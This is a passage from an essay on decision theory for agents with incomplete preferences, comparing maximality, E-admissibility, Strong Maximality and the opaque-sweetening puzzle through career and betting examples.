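# How an agent with incomplete preferences should choose

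## What incomplete preferences are and how they differ from indifference

In decision theory, an agent has incomplete preferences when, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, rules this out. It holds that a rational agent assigns a number, a utility, to every outcome and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the agent must either prefer one option or be indifferent. People choosing between two careers often don't seem to have complete preferences, and economists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the last century over whether that is a failing. The best-known objection is that a trader could lead such an agent, through swaps that each look acceptable, to a result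 plainly worse than the one it started with. The dispute has recently become practical, because some AI safety researchers propose building machines with deliberately incomplete preferences.

The definitions all start from one relation. An agent weakly prefers X to Y (in symbols, X ≿ Y) when it likes X at least as much as Y. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines the other relations from this one, according to whether it holds in each direction:

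| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X, X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y, Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference, X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap, X ∥ Y |

The completeness axiom states that for any options X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both). When neither holds, the two options are incomparable for that agent. Completeness is one of the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows, and it has long been the least popular of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form, thought it "very dubious" that treating completeness as valid was an appropriate idealisation (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). The economist Robert Aumann thought all the axioms inaccurate as descriptions of people, but found only completeness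 "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a claim about how people's preferences ought to be.

### The souring test

An agent might take either X or Y whether it is indifferent between them or has a gap, so a single choice can't reveal the difference. Neither can a survey that forces people to pick one of two options, a problem that *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines. Gustafsson points out that if we turned all the indifferences of an agent who satisfies expected utility theory into gaps, the resulting agent would be the same for practical purposes.

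A small loss can reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or has incomplete preferences over them. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) discusses a person choosing between a career in law, A, and a career as a clarinettist, B. Suppose that two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, capture what the person cares about, with scores of A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10), and that each extra €1,000 adds 1 to both scores. The person prefers one option to another only when the two functions agree. They disagree about A and B, so the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, written A ∥ B. If A came with a loss of €1,000, its scores would fall to (9, −1), and the functions would still disagree, so the person would still have no preference. Someone who was indifferent between A and B would instead prefer B once A came with the loss.

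Let A− be the law option with a salary €1,000 lower. It is a souring of A (the same option made slightly worse) and scores (9, −1). Both scores are lower than A's, so A ≻ A−. But A− still scores higher than B on u₁ (9 against 0) and lower on u₂ (−1 against 10), so A− ∥ B.

An indifferent person with transitive preferences (if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z) could not have these preferences. Suppose A ∼ B. Then B ≿ A and A ≿ A−, so B ≿ A−. If A− ≿ B also held, then A− ≿ B ≿ A would give A− ≿ A, which contradicts A ≻ A−. Therefore B ≻ A−, which means an indifferent person would prefer the clarinet if the law salary fell by a single euro. So if a small loss on one side does not settle the comparison, the agent was not indifferent.

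The same test works with a small gain, or sweetening, in what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small improvement argument. In Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), a diner finds apple pie neither tastier nor less tasty than lemon sorbet. Whipped cream makes the pie tastier, yet the diner still doesn't find it tastier than the sorbet, so the original pie and the sorbet were not equally tasty. The diner may just be bad at telling, but Chang replies that one can enlarge the improvement until it exceeds any margin of error, and that you are the final authority on how something tastes to you right now. That is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, where people are often wrong about how either life would go. There Chang falls back on the claim that a person can be practically certain that neither career is better, and that they aren't equal, without strictly knowing it.

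Suppose an agent doesn't rank two options, but making either one even slightly worse would lead it to prefer the other. Gustafsson treats such a pair as a case of indifference, since the difference has no practical consequences. Gustafsson also assumes, more contentiously, that if one of two unranked options can be made somewhat worse without the agent coming to prefer the other, the same is true of the other option. This holds in the career example, since B− = (−1, 9) is also unranked against A. If the law salary falls by more than €10,000, however, both functions favour the clarinet, and if it rises by more than €10,000, both favour law. The two careers are incomparable across the €20,000 range in between. An agent with complete preferences would be indifferent at only one salary.

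### A set of utility functions in place of one

The pair u₁ and u₂ is a small instance of a general method, which represents incomplete preferences by a set U of utility functions:

X ≿ Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

Strict preference then means a score at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. (Some writers ask for higher on all of them. The versions differ only over ties, and there are none among A, A− and B.)

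Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility for agents with gaps. It centred on a single function that respects the agent's strict preferences: if X ≻ Y, then u(X) > u(Y). The condition runs one way only, and that is the trouble with it. The average of the two career scores is a function of this kind. It gives A 5, B 5 and A− 4, and so correctly puts A above A−. It also puts B above A−, which the person does not. Someone who knew only the averages couldn't work out which differences stood for preferences and which stood for nothing. No cleverer choice of function would help, because any single function that matched ≿ in both directions would make the preferences complete. McCarthy and colleagues give this as the reason that later work turned to sets of functions. (Aumann also had a theorem to repair. Aumann's correction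 of 1964 conceded that Theorem B of the original paper was false as it stood, though true when finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.)

The result that does for sets what von Neumann and Morgenstern did for single functions is due to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. Leonetti (2022) restates it in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*. The options are now lotteries p and q, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. If the preferences satisfy certain axioms, there is a set U such that

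p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

The axioms are the usual expected-utility axioms without completeness. Weak preference must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. Independence requires that mixing p and q in the same proportion with the same third lottery never changes how they compare. Continuity requires that a ranking that holds all the way along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds at the limit. The 2004 theorem covers lotteries over a compact metric space of outcomes. Leonetti proves a counterpart for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes drawn from a countable set, and shows that it fails for some preferences when the set is uncountable.

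So an agent can give up completeness and keep nearly everything else in expected utility theory, but it loses a common scale for its utility functions. Multiplying every u₂ score by 100, so that the clarinet career scores 1,000 instead of 10, changes no preferences, because the representation compares scores only within each function. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ to the set also changes nothing, since any option that scores higher than another on both functions also scores higher on their average. The matching tens in the example therefore don't mean that the careers are evenly balanced, and there is no fact about how strongly the person leans towards A over B. An agent with one utility function can settle every choice by maximising utility, but this person can't use that rule to choose between A and B.

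Leonetti interprets the set as a family of complete preferences that must be unanimous. These preferences might belong to several people deciding jointly, who act only when a change is good for some and bad for none, or to one person unsure of their future tastes.

### What a gap may express

The numbers don't show why the functions disagree, and philosophers are divided about the reason. Most philosophers write about which option is better, while decision theorists write about which one the agent prefers, but the philosophers' accounts also apply to any agent that prefers what is better.

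Joseph Raz traces incomplete preferences to incommensurable values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of the word. In the weak sense, no scale measures how much better one thing is than another, though one may still be better. As Chang observes, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is clearly better. Raz means the strong sense, in which the two things can't be ranked at all, and only this sense yields a gap. If careers in law and the clarinet are incommensurable in Raz's sense, it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good, so there is a true gap between them and the completeness axiom fails.

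Chang agrees that neither career need be better and that they need not be equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. On this view, parity is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, and paradigm hard choices are between options that are on a par. Part of the case for parity is that people exercise rational agency in settling such choices, which would be odd if the options could not be compared. By the definitions above, parity still counts as a true gap, because neither career is at least as good as the other, though Chang would not call the careers incomparable. A set of utility functions does not distinguish parity from incomparability, because it leaves A and B unranked in both cases.

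Unlike the other accounts, John Broome's leaves no gap in the ranking, which is complete but unsettled. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares a row of secure careers that differ only in income with one adventurous career. The best-paid secure jobs are better than the adventure and the worst-paid are worse. In the middle, on Broome's view, "better" is vague, much as "red" is vague for colours that shade into orange, and it is neither true nor false that the secure job is better. Suppose that each acceptable way of making "better" precise puts some weight w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂, and so ranks all the careers completely. With w at one half, law and the clarinet tie; with w at 0.55, the clarinet ties with A−. As w runs from 0 to 1, the law salary that ties with the clarinet covers exactly the €20,000 band found earlier. On the most widely held theory of vagueness, a statement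 is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. So it is true that law is better, or the clarinet is better, or they are equal, even though none of the three is true by itself.

Broome first defended this view with the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. He argues that if you had to award a prize to one of them, you would not hesitate. The principle implies that a true gap must have sharp edges, such as an exact salary at which law stops being better, and Broome finds it incredible that there is an edge no one could detect. In the later chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he concedes that Luke Elson has found a counterexample to the principle, if a contrived one, and argues instead that a pay rise ought to bring law closer to being better than the clarinet, even when it isn't enough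 to make it better. Vagueness allows for this, since A beats B for every w above 0.5, while A− beats B only for w above 0.55. In a true gap, A and A− stand in the same relation to B. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, and Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, reaches the same view without the collapsing principle. Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate which career is better, any arbitrary way of resolving the matter would do, and the choice would no longer be hard. I don't think any of these arguments is decisive, but the answer matters for the money-pump argument for transitivity, which Gustafsson argues fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, and works if they must be complete and may only be indeterminate.

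A gap in preferences can also come from beliefs. Suppose a person cares only about money. Law pays €40,000 for certain, while the clarinet pays €100,000 with an orchestral post and nothing without one. The evidence only narrows the probability of getting a post to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the clarinet's expected pay lies anywhere from €30,000 to €60,000. If the person prefers an option only when it does better on every probability in that range, law and the clarinet are unranked, and they stay unranked if the law salary drops by €1,000. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in beliefs, whereas the original career example involved indecisiveness in tastes. An agent can have both, and Nau shows in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that a set of probabilities paired with utilities then represents its preferences. A gap that comes from beliefs is a true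 gap in the preferences, even though the person's tastes are complete, and news about the post could close it. By contrast, an agent that has an exact probability but hasn't yet worked it out has a complete ranking and just doesn't know what it is.

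## Maximality and E-admissibility: two rules for a single choice

An option X is optimal in a menu M (the set of available options) if X ≿ Y for every Y in M, meaning that the agent likes X at least as much as everything else on offer. An agent with complete preferences can always choose an optimal option, but a preferential gap can leave a menu without one. Suppose the person in the earlier example has to choose between law, A = (10, 0), and the clarinet, B = (0, 10). They don't weakly prefer either career to the other, so neither is optimal. If they could choose only optimal options, they would have to turn down both careers.

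People often have to choose before they have finished ranking their options. The economist Amartya Sen (1997) called this "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, and proposed that the chosen option need only be maximal, not best. An option X is maximal in M if M contains no Y such that Y ≻ X, and the rule of maximality permits any maximal option. Both careers, A and B, are maximal. If the slightly worse law job A− is also available, A and B are still maximal but A− is not, because A ≻ A−.

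A finite menu always contains a maximal option, provided the agent's strict preferences never form a cycle. If the agent starts with any option and keeps moving to one it strictly prefers, it never returns to an option it has left. Because the menu is finite, the agent must eventually stop, and the option where it stops is maximal.

Sen also showed that an agent who follows maximality chooses as if it were optimising with a different ranking, in which X is at least as good as Y unless the agent strictly prefers Y to X. That ranking is complete but not transitive, because it puts A level with B and B level with A−, but A above A−. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, discuss the same trade-off for agents who consider several probability distributions. The ranking is transitive but incomplete if an option must do at least as well on every distribution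 to count as at least as good, and complete but not transitive if one distribution is enough.

The philosopher Isaac Levi wanted a stricter rule. An option X is E-admissible in M if some utility function u in the agent's set U gives u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every Y in M. Levi first framed the rule for sets of probabilities (the E stands for "expectation") and called the version for values V-admissibility, but the idea is the same, so this report uses "E-admissibility" for both. As Jitendranath (2024) summarises it in *Optimization and Beyond*, each function in Levi's set is a permissible way of evaluating the options, and a rational agent chooses only options that come out best on at least one of them. The agent hasn't settled on one of these evaluations, but it knows that any other option would be a mistake whichever one it settled on.

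The statistician Peter Walley, who worked on imprecise probabilities, favoured maximality. He took an agent's dispositions to accept and refuse bets as basic, and used a set of probabilities to represent them. On that view, no single probability in the set has special significance, so it is hard to see why an option must be best under one of them to be permissible.

Apart from ties, the definitions differ only in the order of two phrases. X is maximal if, for every rival, there is a function that ranks X at least as high as that rival. X is E-admissible if there is a function that ranks X at least as high as every rival. Under maximality a different function can do the job against each rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, but some maximal options are not E-admissible. (Ties need a small repair. The option (10, 0) ties for best on u₁ against (10, 5), although the agent prefers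 (10, 5). Seamus Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, repairs the rule by also striking out any option to which the agent prefers another.)

### A compromise that is never best

Suppose there is a third career, legal work for an orchestra, which scores 4 on both functions, so C = (4, 4). It scores higher than A on u₂ and higher than B on u₁, so the person prefers neither A nor B to it, and all three careers are maximal. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, the weighted average is 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. The larger of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always at least 5, so C is never best. Let C′ = (6, 6) be a better-paid version of the same job.

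| Weight on u₁ | A | B | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

So maximality permits C and E-admissibility forbids it. Which verdict is right depends on what kind of gap there is between the careers. If Raz is correct and the gap is a true one, then nothing on the menu is better than C, and it is hard to see what the person does wrong by taking it. On Broome's view, "better" is merely vague, and however one makes it precise, either A or B comes out better than C. It is then true that one of them is better than C, though it isn't true of A in particular or of B in particular. Someone who takes C is certain to have passed up a better career, so E-admissibility looks like the right rule.

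Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* presents the same case with payoffs a tenth the size and with beliefs in place of tastes. Option f pays 1 in one state of the world and 0 in the other, option g does the reverse, and option h pays 0.4 in both. The probability of each state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Again all three options are maximal and only f and g are E-admissible. But a third, more cautious rule, Γ-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It picks only h, which E-admissibility forbids, because h guarantees 0.4 while the expected utility of f or g could be as low as 0.25.

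Caution can't justify choosing career C in the same way, because a worst case across u₁ and u₂ compares scores on functions that have no common scale. Adding 20 to every u₂ score changes no preferences, but it changes the careers' scores to (10, 20), (0, 30) and (4, 24), which gives the law career the best worst case. In the betting example the utilities are fixed and only the probabilities vary, so the worst cases are comparable.

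### Mixtures of functions and mixtures of options

C′ = (6, 6) is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it is E-admissible if the agent's set includes the weighted averages of u₁ and u₂, but not if the set contains only u₁ and u₂, since it is best on neither. Adding the averages doesn't change any preferences. Two agents with the same preferences over every pair of options could therefore face the same menu, and E-admissibility would permit only one of them to choose C′. Maximality never does this, because it depends only on the preferences.

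Levi required the set to include the averages. For tastes that seems reasonable, since someone torn between two careers surely may give some weight to both of the things they care about. (The size of the band from 0.4 to 0.6 means nothing, incidentally, because the two functions have no common scale.)

Seidenfeld and colleagues give a case where the averages are harder to accept. Two experts disagree about a patient. Expert 1 puts the chance of an allergy at 0.4 and the chance of sunshine at 0.2, while expert 2 puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the weather as irrelevant to the allergy. Treatment T₁ is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy, T₂ is worth 1 if the patient has the allergy, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The odd third option, T₃, is to pay 0.01, then give T₁ if it is cloudy and T₂ if it is sunny.

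T₁, T₂ and T₃ are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.55 by expert 1's probabilities and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.55 by expert 2's, so neither expert would choose T₃. If the set also includes the fifty-fifty average of their probabilities, T₃ becomes E-admissible, because by that average T₁ and T₂ are worth 0.5 each and T₃ is still worth 0.55. The average also makes sunshine evidence of an allergy, which both experts deny. Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that a set of probabilities shouldn't always have to include its averages. Their argument is good if the set records what two experts think, but weaker if it represents one doctor who doesn't know which expert to trust. That doctor can reasonably take a sunny day as a sign that expert 2, who predicted it, knows better.

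Agents can also mix their options. If the person flips a fair coin to decide between law and the clarinet, the flip has an expected score of 5 on each function. That is higher than C's score on both, so the person prefers the flip to C, and C is no longer maximal. Any coin that lands on A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 also beats C. No coin beats C′, because the two expected scores of any coin flip between A and B add up to 10, and those of C′ add up to 12.

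This is an instance of a general result, which Seidenfeld and colleagues take from the economist David Pearce. On a finite menu, if no probability distribution over the states makes an option best, then some gamble over the other options is better than it in every state. So a defender of E-admissibility can argue that C was never worth choosing, since people can nearly always toss a coin instead. But the coin helps only someone who will abide by the result. Once it has landed on law, the person holds A, which they do not prefer to C, so their preferences would let them switch. It is also disputed whether a gamble can be better than C when neither of its prizes is. Seamus Bradley rejects the argument outright, on the grounds that an agent choosing from {A, B, C} has no reason to care what would be choiceworthy on a longer menu that it isn't facing.

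The rules agree when the agent has one utility function. Ties aside, they also agree on any menu of two options, since with a single rival the order of the phrases makes no difference. Walley proved that the same holds when the menu contains every mixture of its options and the set of probabilities is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and every average of its members. Both conditions matter, because without the coin the rules disagree about C, and without the averages they disagree about C′ even if the coin is available.

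Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, extend Walley's result to open sets of probabilities (ones that include none of their boundary), so long as the menu consists of mixtures of finitely many options. They also construct a set that includes only part of its boundary, for which the rules disagree even though the agent can mix options freely. It would be hard to find a practical decision that depended on which boundary points the set includes, so in practice an agent can use either rule if it can randomise and its set of probabilities contains all averages of its members.

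### Pairs and menus

One can find out whether C is maximal by comparing it with A and then with B, but this doesn't work for E-admissibility. C is E-admissible in {A, C}, because it is best on u₂, and in {B, C}, because it is best on u₁, but it is not E-admissible in {A, B, C}. Someone who knew the person's choice from every pair of careers would wrongly predict that C was allowed in a choice from all three.

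Decision theorists describe such patterns with choice functions. A choice function takes a menu and returns the options that the agent may choose from it, and consistency conditions specify how the options it returns from different menus should be related. Seamus Bradley and Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss four of the five conditions below. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, use the fifth, path independence, as a minimal requirement of rationality in a model of a robot deciding whether to defer to a human.

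| Condition | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction: an option permissible on a menu stays permissible when other options drop out | satisfies | satisfies |
| Path independence: narrowing down part of the menu first makes no difference to the result | satisfies | satisfies |
| Union: an option permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the two combined | satisfies | violates |
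| Mixing: an option that would be impermissible if mixtures were available is impermissible without them | violates | satisfies |
| All-or-nothing: if a new option makes one permissible option impermissible, it does the same to all of them | violates | violates |

We should expect an agent with gaps in its preferences to violate all-or-nothing. If a sweetened law career, A+, is added to the menu {A, B}, the person may no longer take A but may still take B. An agent whose choices satisfy both contraction and all-or-nothing behaves as if its preferences were complete and transitive, so an agent with gaps has to violate one of them, and it should give up all-or-nothing.

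The serious disagreement is about union. If you would be willing to order steak when the alternative is fish, and also when the alternative is chicken, then it seems you should be willing to order it when the menu has all three. E-admissibility can violate this principle. Seamus Bradley counts that against the rule, and concludes that it is no improvement on maximality. Levi's own theory has a worse problem, because it adds a second step, in which the agent chooses the E-admissible option with the best worst case. Let t = (10, 0), u = (3, 3) and v = (−1, 8) be bets that pay these amounts on heads and tails, with a coin of unknown bias. From {t, u} the agent takes u, which is sure to pay 3. Adding v makes u inadmissible, and t has a better worst case than v. So the agent switches from u to t because of an option it doesn't choose, which violates contraction as well.

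Seidenfeld and colleagues see the dependence on whole menus as a strength, because it lets choices reveal more about the agent. Pairwise preferences can't show whether the person's set contains the equal-weights average of u₁ and u₂, but a menu of three options can. If the menu is A, B and a career that scores (5, 5), all three tie at w = 0.5, and A or B is ahead at any other weight. So under E-admissibility the person may take (5, 5) only if equal weights are in the set. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that for any two different sets of probabilities, there is a finite menu on which E-admissibility gives different verdicts. This is a good reason to study E-admissibility if one wants to describe an agent's beliefs in full, but it does little to show that a person who takes C has chosen badly.

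### Strong Maximality

Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, objects to maximality on different grounds. Suppose a teacher knows pupils' marks only as ranges:

| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two pupils as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann is better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob at maths and worse in English, and the teacher ranks the two equally. Ann and Carol are level in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. The teacher must give one of the three a prize. Maximality rules out Bob, the only pupil ranked below another, and permits both Ann and Carol. Richard Bradley finds this odd because the teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally,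 so if Bob is ruled out, Carol should be too.

Under Strong Maximality, an option X is permissible if the agent strictly prefers nothing on the menu to X, or to any option that a chain of indifferences connects to X. One can apply the rule by first eliminating every option to which the agent prefers another, then repeatedly eliminating whatever the agent ranks equally with something already eliminated. Bob is eliminated because the agent prefers Ann, then Carol because the agent ranks her equally with Bob, so Ann gets the prize. The rule violates the union condition, since Carol could win against Ann alone or against Bob alone, but not against both.

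The teacher's ranking is not transitive. If it were, Ann ≻ Bob and Bob ∼ Carol would give Ann ≻ Carol, and maximality would rule out Carol by itself. The two rules always agree when preferences are transitive, including when they come from a set of utility functions. Richard Bradley accepts this but argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be transitive, because transitivity would force the teacher to compare Ann with Carol. Bradley instead proposes a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, which rules out cycles of weak preference that contain a strict preference. Strong Maximality permits at least one option from every finite menu exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent.

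The example is less convincing than the rule. The teacher calls Bob and Carol equal because each is better at one subject, but by the souring test, such cases usually involve a preferential gap. One more mark in English for Bob would surely not put him ahead of Carol. If the teacher does have a gap between them, there is no chain of indifference to rule Carol out, so Strong Maximality permits choosing her. The rule matters most for its use in later work, such as Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality, which adapts it to whole plans.

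### Is a maximal option a permissible one?

Almost everyone in this literature agrees that an agent shouldn't choose an option when it prefers another available one. Sen goes further and accepts maximality, the rule that an agent may choose an option if it prefers no other available option to it. Seamus Bradley doubts this, and compares maximality to a vegetarian's rule of crossing out every dish with meat in it. Some of the remaining dishes are better than others, and some may not be worth eating.

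Bradley's example is a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. The other pays a penny for certain, plus £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. With a fair coin, the first bet is worth 50p and the second about 1.1p. But if the coin almost never lands heads, or almost always does, the second bet is worth a fraction of a penny more. If the agent can't rule out any bias, the second bet is maximal. It is also E-admissible, so Levi's rule doesn't exclude it either. Bradley concludes that maximality is a necessary condition on rational choice and that nobody has yet found a satisfactory sufficient one. The example depends partly on an extreme set of beliefs, since few people think that a coin might land heads every time. Still, it shows that a rule will permit some bad bets if it depends only on whether some function favours an option, and not on how many do or by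 how much.

Jitendranath argues that maximality isn't sufficient because some choices are hard, meaning that no option is justified. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Neither option is better, so both are maximal, and Sen's rule implies that she has a justified choice. Jitendranath rejects this implication and proves that if every maximal option is justified, there are no hard choices at all. Jitendranath assumes that adding an option to a menu can't create a hard choice if the agent could justifiably choose between the new option and whatever it would have chosen before. At least one of any two options is maximal, so if every maximal option is justified, no pair is a hard choice. Any larger menu can be built from a pair by adding one option at a time, so no larger menu is a hard choice either.

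The proof is sound, but Sen could accept its conclusion. One can say that Sophie's choice is terrible because of what she loses either way and still hold that saving one child is not irrational. Insisting that neither option is justified gives her no guidance, and she has to act regardless.

A more promising approach starts from the distinction between choosing and picking that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in 1977. A shopper chooses soup over salad for a reason, but picks one of fifty identical cans without one. Preferences can explain why a person turned down A−, but not why the person took A over B. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley argues that taking one of two incomparable options is also picking, but that, unlike with identical cans, some ways of picking are more rational than others. A series of careless picks between incomparable options can leave an agent worse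 off than it needed to be, which can't happen when the agent is indifferent between the options and its preferences are transitive.

Bradley therefore denies that every maximal option is permissible, but also denies that a permissible option must be best on some function, because that would exclude compromises like C. On this account, the agent's preferences rule out A− but don't settle whether to choose A or B. Bradley thinks the commitments that come with the agent's earlier choices can then decide, while Chang appeals to an act of will, by which a person gives themselves a reason to take one option when all their other reasons fail to settle the choice.

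One might call taking the law career permissible, meaning that the person's preferences license it, or only not irrational, meaning that nothing in their preferences counts decisively against it, though some further consideration might. Broome's view favours the second, weaker verdict. If only the best career is permissible and it is indeterminate which career is best, it is indeterminate whether law is permissible, and the most one can say is that choosing it isn't determinately a mistake. The weaker verdict is also safer on the other accounts, because it doesn't go beyond what the preferences establish. For someone who chooses between law and the clarinet once, with no earlier decisions to be consistent with, both verdicts lead to the same advice, which is to take either. The advice can differ for someone who has already turned down a better-paid clarinet job and is now considering a worse-paid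 one.

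## Choosing between gambles whose outcomes are incomparable

Suppose the person has to choose between lottery tickets whose prizes are careers. Ticket L gives law if a fair coin lands heads and the clarinet if it lands tails. Ticket R gives the clarinet on heads and law on tails. Ticket L+ is the same as L, but with €1,000 added to the salary of whichever career it gives.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails | Expected scores on u₁ and u₂ |
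|---|---|---|---|
| L | A = (10, 0) | B = (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| R | B = (0, 10) | A = (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
| L+ | A+ = (11, 1) | B+ = (1, 11) | (6, 6) |

L+ seems the obvious choice because it offers the same careers as R at the same odds, with more money. But if the coin lands heads, L+ yields A+ and R yields B, and if it lands tails, L+ yields B+ and R yields A. In both cases, the person has no preference between the two outcomes. They therefore know before the coin lands that L+ will not give them an outcome they prefer to the one R would give, so it is unclear why they must choose L+.

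The puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). It gets its name because the person can see the sweetener but not the career that comes with it. It arises for anyone who has no preference between two options and would still have none if either were slightly improved, as is typical of a preferential gap. Maximality and E-admissibility both require L+, since its expected utility is 6 and R's is 5 on every utility function in the set. Anyone who thinks R is permissible must therefore reject comparing gambles by a set of utility functions, not just one rule for applying it.

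### Two principles that conflict

Gamble X stochastically dominates gamble Y if, for every possible outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to yield something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely. The principle of stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer the dominant gamble. L+ has a one-half chance of yielding something at least as good as A+, while R has no chance, and the same is true for B+. L+ and R have the same one-half chance of yielding something at least as good as A, and likewise for B, so L+ dominates R.

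Statewise maximality compares what the gambles yield in each state of the world, here heads and tails. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) formulate it as the principle that if, in every state, an agent may lack a preference for X's outcome over Y's, then it may lack a preference for X over Y. So the person may take R.

The case for stochastic dominance is that nobody has a reason to care which side of a fair coin a prize goes with. L+ is better than L however the coin lands, and L differs from R only in which career goes with which side. The result is the same if we consider each thing the person cares about separately. On u₁, L+ is 11 ahead of R on heads and 9 behind on tails. On u₂, it is 9 behind on heads and 11 ahead on tails. On each measure, the possible gain is larger than the equally likely loss. Hare sides with L+, and so does Ralf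 Bader in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017). Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar* (since retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*), add that stochastic dominance holds in both expected utility theory and its main rivals, which allow more aversion to risk.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives the best case for R. Suppose you want to give cash to either a free-meals programme or a school arts programme. Neither outcome is better than the other, and a small improvement to one of them wouldn't change that. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but you have forgotten which is which. As you set off, you see a traveller with a heavy suitcase walking east. If you go east, you can offer a lift, so every value function gives that direction the higher expected value. But you are certain that going east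 won't lead to a better outcome, because adding a lift to either donation doesn't make it better than the other. Schoenfield holds that expected value matters only as a guide to value, so when you are certain that neither option will turn out better, you aren't required to take either. On this view, a theory that requires you to go east has an "expected-value fetish".

Hare also considers a second argument, which appeals to deference. The person knows that if they could see the coin, they would have no preference between the two prizes, whichever way it had landed. It seems permissible for them to adopt now the attitude they know they would have if they were better informed.

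Francis and Gustafsson reply that this kind of deference often goes wrong. Say one ticket gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you A on heads and A+ on tails. Once you know how the coin landed, you won't be indifferent between them, but you should be indifferent now. Or say you can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. If you knew how the coin would land, you would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it can still be right not to bet. Anyone who defends the argument therefore has to explain why an agent may copy its better-informed self's lack of preference when it shouldn't copy these other attitudes.

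Schoenfield's argument doesn't depend on deference, but Francis and Gustafsson think the idea behind it also supports too much. Suppose we judge gambles state by state and count a state as neutral when its outcomes are incomparable. Now consider three tickets that pay out according to which of three balls the person draws from an urn:

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| J₁ | A+ | B | A |
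| J₂ | A | A+ | B |
| J₃ | B | A | A+ |

J₁'s prize is better than J₂'s if the ball is red, and their prizes are incomparable if it is white or blue. So if incomparable states are neutral, the person should prefer J₁ to J₂. By the same reasoning, they should prefer J₂ to J₃ and J₃ to J₁, which is a cycle. Brian Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* finds the same flaw in ethics. Many writers hold that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and "not worse" for anyone else. If some lives are incomparable, that principle produces cycles too. To avoid them, it has to require that the change be at least as good for everyone else.

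Ryan Doody defends a weaker principle, which permits but doesn't require the person to choose an option that is never worse than its rival and sometimes better. It has some appeal, because stochastic dominance can require the person to take a ticket that might turn out worse than its rival and can't turn out better. If €500 is added to every prize of J₂, for example, stochastic dominance requires the person to take the improved J₂ over J₁, although it is €500 worse than J₁ if the ball is red and its prizes are incomparable with J₁'s otherwise. Francis and Gustafsson answer that Doody's reasons for permitting J₁ are equally reasons for preferring it, which brings back the cycle. Their answer is a little quick, because Doody can hold that an incomparable state leaves a comparison unsettled without holding that the state is irrelevant.

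### Why L and R should be equally good

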